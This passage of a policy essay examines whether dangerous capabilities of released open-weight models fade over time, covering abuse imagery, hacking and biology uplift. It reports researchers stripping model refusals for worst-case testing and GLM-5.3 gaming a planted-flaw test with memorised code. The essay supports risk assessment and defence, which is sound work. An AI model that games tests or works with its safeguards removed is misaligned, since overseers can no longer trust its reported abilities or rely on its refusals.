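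Such models also circulate on public sites. In 2025, Will Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute reported finding almost 35,000 publicly downloadable models for imitating identifiable people, with almost 15 million downloads since November 2022. 96% of the models targeted women, and many showed signs of being intended for sexual imagery. People had built them on Stable Diffusion and on Flux, an image generator released in 2024. Most were on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, and the news site 404 Media found that users had moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

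The Internet Watch Foundation identified 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than the year before (*‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown*, 2026). Reports containing such material rose much faster, from 193 to 491, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). In the first half of 2026, children in the UK used a reporting service 420 times for images they believed were faked, compared with 397 times in all of 2025. Some of these images may have been made with ordinary editing software, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*.

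The Internet Watch Foundation counts what its analysts find but does not report which generator made each image, so these numbers do not show that old models are responsible. It recorded 13 AI-made videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. Most of that increase probably came from newer systems, since Stable Diffusion 1.5 generates still images. If the two years' totals are comparable, the number of still images fell from about 7,000 to about 4,600. Offenders seem to adopt new tools when those tools offer something more, as OpenRouter's customers do.

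The evidence shows that the capability has persisted through a takedown, a site ban and several generations of newer models. Governments have started to target the people who use it. In February 2025 the UK government announced a new offence of making, possessing or supplying an image generator designed for child abuse. Such a law can't recall any files, but it can make them less available in practice, because people who fear prosecution may not keep or share them.

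### Models that improve after release

A developer who tests a model before publishing it measures only what people can do with it at that time. As Toner warned, somebody may later find a technique that makes it more capable. In February 2023, for example, Lvmin Zhang and colleagues published ControlNet, an addition to Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lets users fix the pose or outline of a picture, which the original model could not do reliably. The account that hosts ControlNet, lllyasviel, has 4.7% of the downloads that Longpre and colleagues counted.

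Language models have also improved with further training. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, with an ECI score of 133.1. It then used reinforcement learning to teach the same underlying model to reason at length, and released the result as R1 less than a month after V3, with a score of 139.7. DeepSeek later said this extra training cost $294,000, a small fraction of what the underlying model had cost.

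Outsiders can do something similar. In early 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues took an open Qwen model from September 2024 and fine-tuned it on 1,000 worked solutions collected from one of Google's models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The model's score on a 30-problem mathematics competition rose from 8 to 17, partly because they also made it keep reasoning past the point where it would have stopped. Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed such techniques in 2023 and found that most improved performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, usually for less than 1% of the original training cost.

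A pre-release test can therefore miss a danger. If a harmful task needed R1's abilities, a test of V3 in December 2024 would have found that V3 could not do it, but that result would have been out of date by the end of January. Removing harmful material from the training data, as the UK AI Security Institute and its partners did, is a partial remedy. Casper and colleagues say this filtering has not worked in every attempt and seems to work better for whole scientific fields than for narrow topics.

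Still, such gains are small compared with the progress of new models. The 6.6 points between V3 and R1 equal less than six months of progress at the frontier, which Epoch estimates has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. Fine-tuning does not always help. Vicuna, a popular chatbot that researchers fine-tuned from LLaMA-13B in 2023, scores 93.9, against 99.9 for the original, though the margins of error overlap. The method that Muennighoff and colleagues used is also a form of distillation, so they could not have used it until somebody had built a stronger model.

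Later improvements therefore slow an old model's decline but do not make it a leading model again. While developers keep publishing better models, few people have a reason to upgrade an old one unless it has something its successors lack, as Stable Diffusion 1.5 did. Developers can retest their published models whenever a new technique appears. If a model turns out to be capable of something dangerous, they cannot withdraw it, but they can warn the people who would have to defend against it.

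## Security tests: whether defences overtake a released model

Such a warning is more useful for software than for most things, because a program's maintainers can fix the flaws that attackers use to get in. A flaw is a mistake that lets an outsider do something the program's makers did not intend, and an exploit is software that takes advantage of one. Once the maintainers publish a fix and every user installs it, the exploit no longer works on anyone, even if thousands of copies survive. We should therefore expect a released model to become less useful for hacking as people fix the flaws it can find, unless it keeps finding new ones.

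### How long exploits lasted before AI

The political scientist Max Smeets argued in *A Matter of Time* (2018) that cyberweapons lose their ability to do harm faster than other weapons. How fast depends on the kind of flaw they exploit, the access they need, what they do once inside, and the skill of the attacker and the defender. Smeets concluded that this favours great powers, which can afford to keep replacing the weapons they lose. A free model that finds new flaws could weaken that advantage by helping poorer attackers replace theirs too.

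Secret flaws can last much longer. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, an American research organisation, studied more than 200 of them in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017). On average, 6.9 years passed between a flaw's discovery and its public disclosure. A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders independently found and disclosed about 5.7% of the collection. The data came from a single private group, so the figures may differ for other collections.

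Attackers kept using EternalBlue, an exploit for Microsoft Windows, after Microsoft had released a fix. The US National Security Agency had reportedly used it in secret for more than five years. Microsoft published the fix in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked the exploit in April. In May, criminals or North Korean agents used it to spread WannaCry, which locked the files on more than 200,000 computers and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Victims could have protected themselves by installing the two-month-old update, unless they ran versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer supported. In 2019 the security company ESET reported that attempts to use EternalBlue were at their highest level yet.

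The exploit probably stopped working against a careful bank within weeks of the fix, but it kept working against neglected machines for years, so it makes little sense to give an exploit a single lifetime.

A simple calculation separates the life of an exploit from the ability to find new ones. If an attacker finds f usable flaws a year and each lasts T years, the attacker will on average hold

S = f × T

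usable flaws at any time. Someone who finds two a year that last seven years each has about 14. If defenders cut the average life to three months, the stock falls to half a flaw, meaning that the attacker has nothing to use about half the time or more. But if a model lets the same attacker find 20 a year, the stock goes back up to five. Faster fixing reduces T. For a released model to fade in the way GPT-2 did, f has to fall too, which happens only if the software people use runs out of flaws that the model can find.

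### The head start for defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at attacking software to offer to the public. It gave early access to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the participants, along with more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic provided $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software. The participants were to find and fix flaws in their own code before Mythos Preview or a similar model became widely available, so Glasswing was a deliberate attempt to use what Toner calls the adaptation buffer.

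Mythos Preview's security skills came from general training in coding, reasoning and acting autonomously, not from training for security work. Any developer who built a model equally good at general programming would therefore probably get one that was capable at hacking too, so Anthropic was unlikely to keep the capability scarce for long.

The participants found more than 10,000 flaws, but a flaw remains until someone fixes it, and the fix protects only the people who install it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines the public evidence on how much of this was due to the model. It combines about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well models build exploits, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on this index, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months.

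The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Among 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws disclosed was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also brought a surge in spending, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid to run them as much. Mythos Preview did produce fewer false alarms, which saves maintainers a lot of time.

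The best evidence that defenders can find all the flaws a model is able to detect comes from curl, an unusually heavily audited program for transferring data. Its maintainers had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then reported one minor flaw and four false positives, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. An attacker who later used a similarly capable model on the same code would probably find very little.

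This protection works without recalling the model, but it lasts only as long as the code stays the same and nobody finds a better way to use the model. Few programs have had as much attention as curl. Defenders can sometimes go further with formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets stated requirements. Sundararajan reports in *Black October* that an Anthropic team used it in October while checking more than 100 open-source libraries and found bugs that trillions of test runs had missed. A correct proof also holds against a stronger model, but it covers only the stated requirements.

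### GLM-5.3

The head start lasted less than five months. On 14 August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai delayed publishing the weights for two weeks while it worked on safeguards, giving access only to selected security partners. It then let anyone download the weights.

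Commey's model gives a rough idea of how much that head start helped. At his assumed rates, a typical defender has about a 54% chance of putting protection in place in time with a head start of 143 days, compared with 72% with 1.72 years, the length that comes out best in his baseline. These figures cover a single protective step, which a software company has to repeat for every new flaw.

Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 and concluded that it had crossed an important threshold. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, a set of known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Mythos Preview succeeded in 56. That difference of 1.5 percentage points could easily arise by chance between two equally good models.

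Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws and found exploitable ones in a browser, hardware drivers and network device software. A smaller version of the model turned two publicly known flaws into a working exploit for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention. The researchers could weaken the model's refusals while keeping most of its normal abilities.

GLM-5.3 was further behind on other tests. On ExploitBench, which gives partial credit for progress towards an exploit, Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Mythos 5, the slightly stronger successor of Mythos Preview. In another Z.ai test, reported by Baptista and Chen, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks in six hours and Mythos 5 completed 247. Z.ai claimed a narrow lead on CyberGym, 84.5% to 83.8%, but Epoch AI thinks the best models are essentially at the maximum achievable score on that test,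 so similar scores are weak evidence of similar ability. Nobody has independently verified Z.ai's figures.

The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated cyberattacks, each with several interdependent stages. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. In a similar but not identical test, OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

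Irregular also tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source programs. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had used code it memorised in training. It could compare the altered program with the original, which makes a planted flaw much easier to spot. Such tests may therefore exaggerate how well a model finds flaws that nobody planted. Memorised code also goes out of date as developers rewrite their programs, so this part of the model's skill should fade.

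### How far open models trail in hacking

Two governments have estimated how far open models are behind the frontier in hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), gives results for GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. AISI used 70 short tasks and a few simulated company networks. One of these networks takes 32 steps to break into completely, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* in July 2026. NIST has since evaluated GLM-5.3 as well.

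| Tester | Open-weight models | Lag behind closed models | What the tester compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Leading models of January to September 2025 | 6–10 months | Internal tests |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 4 months | Short tasks |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Just under 7 months | Attacks on simulated networks |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | About 4 months | Overall cyber capability |
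| NIST, in The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | About 4 months | Leading US systems |

Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months for attacking software is at the upper end of AISI's range for 2026, and longer than the four months on Epoch AI's general index. The cyber estimates do not really conflict, since a model can be good at short tasks and still get stuck halfway through a long attack. AISI considers its results from the simulated networks weaker evidence because it has only a few.

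AISI warned that it could not predict from its figures whether open models would soon repeat Mythos Preview's jump. GLM-5.3 did so within five months on Anthropic's count of complete exploits, but fell just short on the partial scores and the timed test.

None of these figures measures how long defenders have before criminals can break into a well-run company. AISI's simulated networks have no staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI's report calls the risk from releasing a dangerous open-weight model "persistent and irreversible", but also describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. These statements are consistent if "irreversible" refers to the model's availability rather than its consequences.

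### The patch gap

Fixing a flaw can help attackers. Firefox is an open-source browser, so anyone can read a fix in its code before Mozilla, its developer, sends the new version to users. During this delay, called the patch gap, an attacker can work out the flaw from the fix and attack people who still have the old version. Developing such an attack used to take considerable time and expertise.

Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reported that Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. (An N-day is a flaw that has been public for some number of days.) The model also produced 8 complete exploits from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, even though Microsoft does not publish the source code.

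In October, Ament, Edelman and Barry of Epoch AI tried something similar with GLM-5.3 (*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, 2026). They gave the model only what an attacker could have known when each version of Firefox came out. For all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, the model built a web page that would have exposed files on a visitor's computer to the attacker. Each success cost about $1,000 of compute. The model had up to 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12. The companies that hosted the model did not block any of the work, although the researchers described it as a security exercise.

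GLM-5.3's six successes do not show that it is better at this than Mythos Preview, which succeeded on 8 of 18. Anthropic counted individual fixes, whereas Ament and colleagues counted browser versions. A new version usually contains several security fixes, and the model needed only one of them to be useful. The studies also set different goals for the exploits.

The $1,000 is the cost of repeating the attack once everything was in place. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including preliminary tests and building a realistic environment. They spent about as much on Chrome and never succeeded. They caution that a stronger open model or better instructions might have produced a different result, but at this level of spending, the choice of browser made a large difference to users' safety.

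Each attack on the most recent versions combined a flaw from the patch gap with the same second flaw, which nobody had published. The researchers reported the second flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in the version released on 27 October. That fix broke all of those exploits for anyone who updated, and Ament and colleagues expect it to make similar attacks harder. But GLM-5.3 is still as good at reading fixes as it was before, and Mozilla regularly publishes new ones. Repeating the experiment on later versions would better test whether Firefox's defences have overtaken the model, because it would show whether GLM-5.3 can find a replacement for the second flaw.

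However good models get, defenders can limit users' exposure by shortening the time between a fix becoming public and users receiving it. Suppose that gap is seven days and a model needs two days to build an exploit. Users are then exposed for five days. A better model that needs only half a day would expose them for six and a half days, and no model could expose them for more than seven. If the developer cuts the gap to two days, the first model has no time left and the better one has a day and a half.

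Ament and colleagues recommend shortening the gap or keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. Firefox and Chrome now update weekly, which the researchers think may still be too slow. They make no claim about whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

### October 2026

The patch gap is short for a browser that updates itself, but it can last for years on a server that nobody maintains. Events in October showed this difference outside the laboratory.

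Between 16 and 23 October, researchers and companies disclosed so many serious security problems that some in the field began to call the month "Black October". Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on*, a security company's review of what followed, lists five incidents in that week. The most important concerned PHP, a programming language that reportedly runs on about 70% of websites. Its two flaws, which researchers named PHP2Shell, could let an outsider take control of a server. The others included flaws in Brotli, which compresses data, the media program Plex, and GitLab, which companies use to store and manage code. Hacktron gives these outcomes:

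| Software | Fix available | Attacks reported by early November |
|---|---|---|
| PHP | 21 October | Many attempts; attackers took over 24 firewalls |
| Brotli | 21 October | US government lists it as exploited; few details |
| Plex | Early August | Confirmed, including hidden cryptocurrency mining |
| GitLab, most severe flaw | 21 October | None |
| GitLab, an earlier flaw | 12 October | Attempts, some still continuing |

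Most of the evidence suggests that the month's events had causes other than the release of GLM-5.3. Sundararajan reports that two security firms, Calif and Wiz, discovered the PHP flaws. Calif used OpenAI's closed models in a programme meant to help defenders, and Wiz used its own models. People had suspected since 2004 that such an attack was possible, but could not make one work. The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026) reports that GitLab's most severe flaw had gone unfixed through 12 years of releases. In the long run, disclosing and fixing such old flaws leaves attackers with fewer to find.

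In the short run, the disclosures showed attackers what to try. Details of the PHP flaws leaked before a fix was ready, and Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit them on 17 October, four days before the official announcement. Cloudflare's chief executive said attempts rose from thousands to millions. Confirmed break-ins were much rarer, partly because attackers have to adapt the exploit to each server. Wiz had seen no complete success in its own data. Researchers found signs of AI-assisted tools on the computers of the group that took over the 24 firewalls, but no direct evidence that AI had written the exploit.

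Hacktron also tested how well models could adapt the PHP exploit to a new target. Closed frontier models did it within hours, but none of the open models it tried succeeded. Hacktron sells security services, so it has a reason to emphasise what frontier models can do. If the result is right, the models that made PHP2Shell most dangerous were not yet ones that anyone could download, though Hacktron expects the gap between closed and open models to narrow.

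How well people maintained their software mattered more than which model found the flaw. GitLab's customer guide, *PHP2Shell* (2026), reports that the PHP project issued corrected releases for versions 8.2 to 8.5. For versions 7.4 to 8.1, it published only source code changes, which users or their suppliers had to apply themselves. The guide also reports that Red Hat left some retired versions of its Linux operating system without a fix. Support for PHP 8.2 ends on 31 December 2026, so a server running it that was easy to repair in October may be hard to repair in 2027.

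The Plex attacks are closer to the EternalBlue case, because criminals were still profiting from the flaws more than two months after a fix became available. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) had predicted in April that attacks on known but unfixed flaws would increase.

Even careful owners have little time to install updates. *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure* (Arghire, 2026) describes attackers who started using another GitLab flaw a day after its announcement in September. A company that installs updates once a month would have been exposed for most of that month, whether or not the attackers had help from AI.

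### Whether an open Mythos would have been manageable

Shortly before the October disclosures, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos Preview in April. He expected more security incidents, but thought they would look like an acceleration of existing trends. His main evidence was that GLM-5.3, which he considered equally capable, had been public for over a month without much visible effect. He also pointed out that warnings about open-weight models were in effect predictions that events could prove wrong.

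Anthropic wrote in April that if such capabilities spread to people who would not use them safely, the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". The podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model.

By the end of October, Lambert had grown nervous about his argument, though he says he largely stands by it in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). He also says he should have been clearer about what he meant by "fine". He now expects an expensive and difficult change in how the industry maintains software, but still thinks people will manage because a flaw alone does little harm. An attacker using the Firefox exploit, for example, would also have to get people to visit the page. He notes that he is not a security expert.

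Both sides have something to gain. Lambert has helped build open models at the Allen Institute for AI and campaigns for more of them. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor, so the company benefits if customers and governments see open weights as dangerous. Z.ai also benefits from a reputation for having matched Mythos, even though it delayed the release because of the risk. Because Anthropic and Z.ai both have reasons to call GLM-5.3 powerful, their agreement is weaker evidence that it is. The results from NIST and Epoch AI are more useful, because neither sells a rival model.

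Lambert's argument relies on GLM-5.3 being as capable as Mythos Preview, and the strongest support for that comes from Anthropic's own test. If the two are equal, the quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release are some evidence about what an open Mythos would have done, but they are poorer evidence if GLM-5.3 is weaker, as the partial scores and Z.ai's timed test suggest. GLM-5.3 also arrived after the Glasswing participants had spent months fixing flaws, whereas in April, when an open Mythos would have been released, nobody had yet checked software with a model of that quality. An uneventful September could therefore mean either that the warnings were exaggerated or that the head start worked.

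Ten weeks is also a short time to judge by. The flaws in RAND's collection stayed secret for almost seven years on average, and an intelligence service that used GLM-5.3 to find new ones would have good reason to keep them secret. Ordinary criminals would probably attract notice sooner. So far the public record fits Lambert's prediction better than Wiblin's, at least for attacks that victims notice and report.

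Saxe's case for lasting harm, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, does not depend on any particular software flaw. He describes cybercrime as an economy in which people break into networks, sell access to one another and move money, and argues that no single task holds it back. A model that runs privately could help with all of these tasks. If he is right, criminals would still find the model useful even if defenders fixed every flaw. Better software would make some of its work harder, but it could still plan, write scripts and help run several attacks at once. The available tests provide little evidence of how much this adds to a criminal's income.

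A commentary in Lawfare accepts that capable models will spread and calls the effort to keep dangerous ones from bad actors unwinnable. It argues that governments should instead concentrate on securing their own and companies' systems for a world in which anyone can run a model at the level of Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. Toner would probably agree, except that she also wants developers to hold new capabilities back for a while.

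### A stronger open model

In the first week of November, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download from its *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face. Before the release, Moonshot tried to make the model worse at hacking by removing data related to cyberattacks from the training material and the reinforcement learning tasks, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Moonshot's figures, which no outsider has checked, show that the published model scored 81.0% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

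The reduction is small, which is unsurprising if the ability to attack software comes mostly from general programming skill, as it did for Mythos Preview. Somebody could also fine-tune the model on the kind of material that Moonshot left out. Moonshot argues that open models help defenders too, because more organisations can inspect their own software, including older systems that get little attention. But the owners of those older systems have been the slowest to install fixes, and a free model helps only if someone runs it and repairs the flaws it finds.

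Even with the reduction, Kimi K3.1 Pro is better at attacks than GLM-5.3. It scores 74.7% on ExploitBench, 20 points more than GLM-5.3, according to a table of Moonshot's results in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. The closed models Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score 91.0% and 100%. GLM-5.3 was the best open model for this work for only about ten weeks. Its replacement didn't help defenders, who now have to check their software against a better model.

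In October the Chinese government proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malicious software and restricting exports of tools that find flaws. The rules are still a draft. Chinese developers currently make the strongest open models, and they might stop releasing ones that are good at hacking if the final rules covered published weights. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro would then remain the best free tools for longer, but maintainers with access to closed models could get further ahead of them each month.

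## Biology: harms that do not depend on having the newest model

If a model can guide someone through growing a known pathogen today, the same model file can do so in ten years, because the procedure will still work and human bodies will be much the same. By contrast, the attackers who used GLM-5.3 in September 2026 had to exploit software flaws before developers fixed them. Mozilla can send Firefox users a fix within about a week, but people become immune to a disease only by catching it or getting vaccinated, and a new vaccine takes months at best.

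Help with making a known pathogen is the capability most likely to stay consequential for as long as it is available. GPT-2 became irrelevant because spammers preferred newer models, but a newer model does not make people harder to infect unless somebody uses it to develop a defence. This conclusion depends on a released model giving enough help to matter and on defences not improving much, and neither is certain.

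### The novice trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of how much models help beginners in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with hardly any laboratory experience for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless, and the participants received training only in safety and the use of AI.

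The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet but no AI. The other 77 also had the best models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous requests. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6%).

A difference of one person is very weak evidence. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks and got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In an analysis they had not planned, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have lowered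 the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

Even the top of that range is well below what computer-based tests had suggested. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI answered biology questions 4.16 times as accurately as novices with only the internet. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on one test of virology troubleshooting, experts scored 22%, novices with AI 28%, and the latest models on their own 55% to 61%. The novices apparently got only part of what the models could offer, and laboratory work required more of them than answering questions did.

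More than half of the trial's internet group managed to grow healthy cells. This surprised the researchers, who had expected it to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Some of the skill that people used to pass on in person had evidently already spread through videos.

### What the trial says about newer models

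By early November 2026, nobody had published a comparable trial with models from 2026. The best available substitute is a reanalysis of the earlier trial. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reconstructed one task from the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They found that only 29 people in the AI group had used both the right materials and the right method. Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41%. The original analysis implied that 56 people had chosen the right materials, which put the rate at about 21% and made manual skill look like the main obstacle. But many of those 56 had asked for several materials and then used the wrong ones.

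The models had often given wrong advice at the planning stage, and Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make these mistakes. That is a reason to expect newer models to help more, but we can't tell from it how much more. The 29 may also have been the most careful workers, and someone who gets better advice can still fail in the lab.

Newer models are still weak at another part of laboratory work, choosing the next experiment. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five leading AI agents the records of 20 real projects in drug discovery and genomics and asked what experiment to run next. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 40% of the grading criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the knowledge they needed but did not apply it. The benchmark, which comes from a company that works in this field, tests original research.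 Repeating a published procedure requires less judgement about what to try next, so the low scores are more reassuring about new pathogens than about known ones.

The trial also differed from real misuse in ways that made success easier in some respects and harder in others. It supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project. But they could not study at home, they had only eight weeks, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work. A determined person might take a year and learn to use the model much better.

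In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict the trial's results before anyone had seen them. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would finish, five times the true figure, and virologists were further off than people with a good general forecasting record. After learning the results, the respondents expected 7% to succeed in a repeat with 2026 models and 11% in 2030. They may have overcorrected, since they had just been badly wrong about one small trial and had not seen the analysis of the models' errors.

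METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published reflections on the trial by one of the people who led it. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. The trial leader proposes running a new trial about every six months, so that developers of closed models can tighten their safeguards if the results are bad. He accepts that this plan does not work for open-weight models.

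### How durable the skill barrier is

Most scholars who have studied past biological weapons programmes think that a lack of skill and organisation held them back more than a lack of information. Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argues that success depended on how managers organised the work and whether staff could share what they knew. She finds the same constraints in large state programmes and in small ones such as that of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists. In her later book of the same title, which draws on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists, she adds that living organisms behave unpredictably and so demand more specialised knowledge. Kathleen Vogel, who studied a former Soviet production plant in Kazakhstan, also concluded that money, recipes and equipment were not enough without the staff's accumulated experience.

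As with nuclear weapons, these obstacles slowed programmes without stopping them. One reviewer, in a discussion of the book hosted by the security studies forum ISSF, describes how central planning, shortages and secrecy led Soviet staff to follow "correct" procedures and even to fake results. The Soviet Union still produced biological weapons on a large scale.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments create a false sense of security when they treat tacit knowledge as a barrier. They point to a Norwegian extremist who carried out complicated chemical work for a bomb without expert training. They think much of what people call tacit knowledge consists of smaller pieces that a model can put into words. They report that three models from 2024 all gave accurate guidance when asked about recovering a virus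 from synthetic DNA. One of them, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, has open weights.

Their evidence comes from conversations in which specialists asked the questions and could tell a good answer from a bad one, which the novices in the trial mostly could not do. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Still, models make fewer such errors each year, and Revill and Jefferson had argued before modern chatbots existed that information technology was already eroding parts of the barrier.

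Ouagrham-Gormley's findings suggest that an open model could matter most by easing the effects of secrecy. She argues that secrecy is especially damaging because people in a covert programme can't freely consult anyone who knows more than they do. They could consult a model on a private computer without anyone else knowing, which could help even if it never taught them hands-on laboratory skills. It would help less with poor management or with buying materials. The barrier is probably real for beginners in 2026, but there is little reason to call it permanent.

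### Horsepox

For people who already have the skill, published information can be enough to recreate a virus that has disappeared from nature. In 2017 it became public that the virologist David Evans and his colleague Ryan Noyce, at the University of Alberta, had made infectious horsepox virus from DNA ordered from a commercial supplier. Other scientists had published the virus's genetic sequence in 2006. Horsepox is a relative of smallpox that is not considered dangerous to people. It no longer seems to circulate in nature, although at least one old specimen survived in a US government collection. The project took about half a year and cost about $100,000, paid for by a company that hoped to develop a better vaccine.

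A World Health Organization committee noted that the horsepox work had not needed exceptional skill, money or time. But Evans had spent much of his career on this family of viruses, and the committee was presumably judging by the standards of a good virology laboratory. The work is therefore weak evidence about what a novice could do with a chatbot.

When the WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, the remaining danger seemed for a while to lie in two guarded official collections of the virus. Once a virus's sequence is public and laboratories can build long stretches of DNA, guarding or destroying the samples is no longer enough to keep people from obtaining it. The WHO forbids laboratories to make the smallpox virus, but people have to keep enforcing that rule. Eradication also made the virus more dangerous, because countries stopped routine vaccination and most people born since then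 have no immunity. An old capability can therefore become more important when a society gives up its defences against it.

### What gpt-oss added in 2025

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to measure how much an open release would add to the risk. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, simulated a well-funded attacker. They trained the model to stop refusing, to search the web, and to do as well as possible on biology tasks. Then they compared it with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

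On OpenAI's four internal biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. It was generally the best of the open models, though often by a small margin. In outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and scored three to five points higher than the DeepSeek model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most of the biology tests, another open model already scored as well as the altered gpt-oss or nearly as well. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to what open models could already do in biology, and released it.

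OpenAI wanted to publish gpt-oss, so it had a reason to favor this conclusion. However, Wallace and colleagues gave the attacker's training only to their own model. The same training would probably have improved the rival models too, which would have made the difference from gpt-oss even smaller.

The comparison is now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI used a fixed threshold, called "High", for models that could give novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. It judged o3 to be below this threshold, but by then it was already treating ChatGPT Agent, another closed product, as above it. If open models trail closed ones by four to eight months, some had probably reached similar general ability by the spring of 2026. This is the kind of gradual rise that Bengio and colleagues warned about, although it does not prove that these open models give novices equal help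 in biology.

### Leaving knowledge out of the model

Filtering acts earlier than the other safeguards because it limits what spreads. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models from scratch for *Deep Ignorance* (2025), the study behind the result from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners. They flagged about 8% of the training documents using a list of key terms, then either removed all of these or, in a milder version, had a second program check some of them and keep the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and the models did no worse on unrelated tasks.

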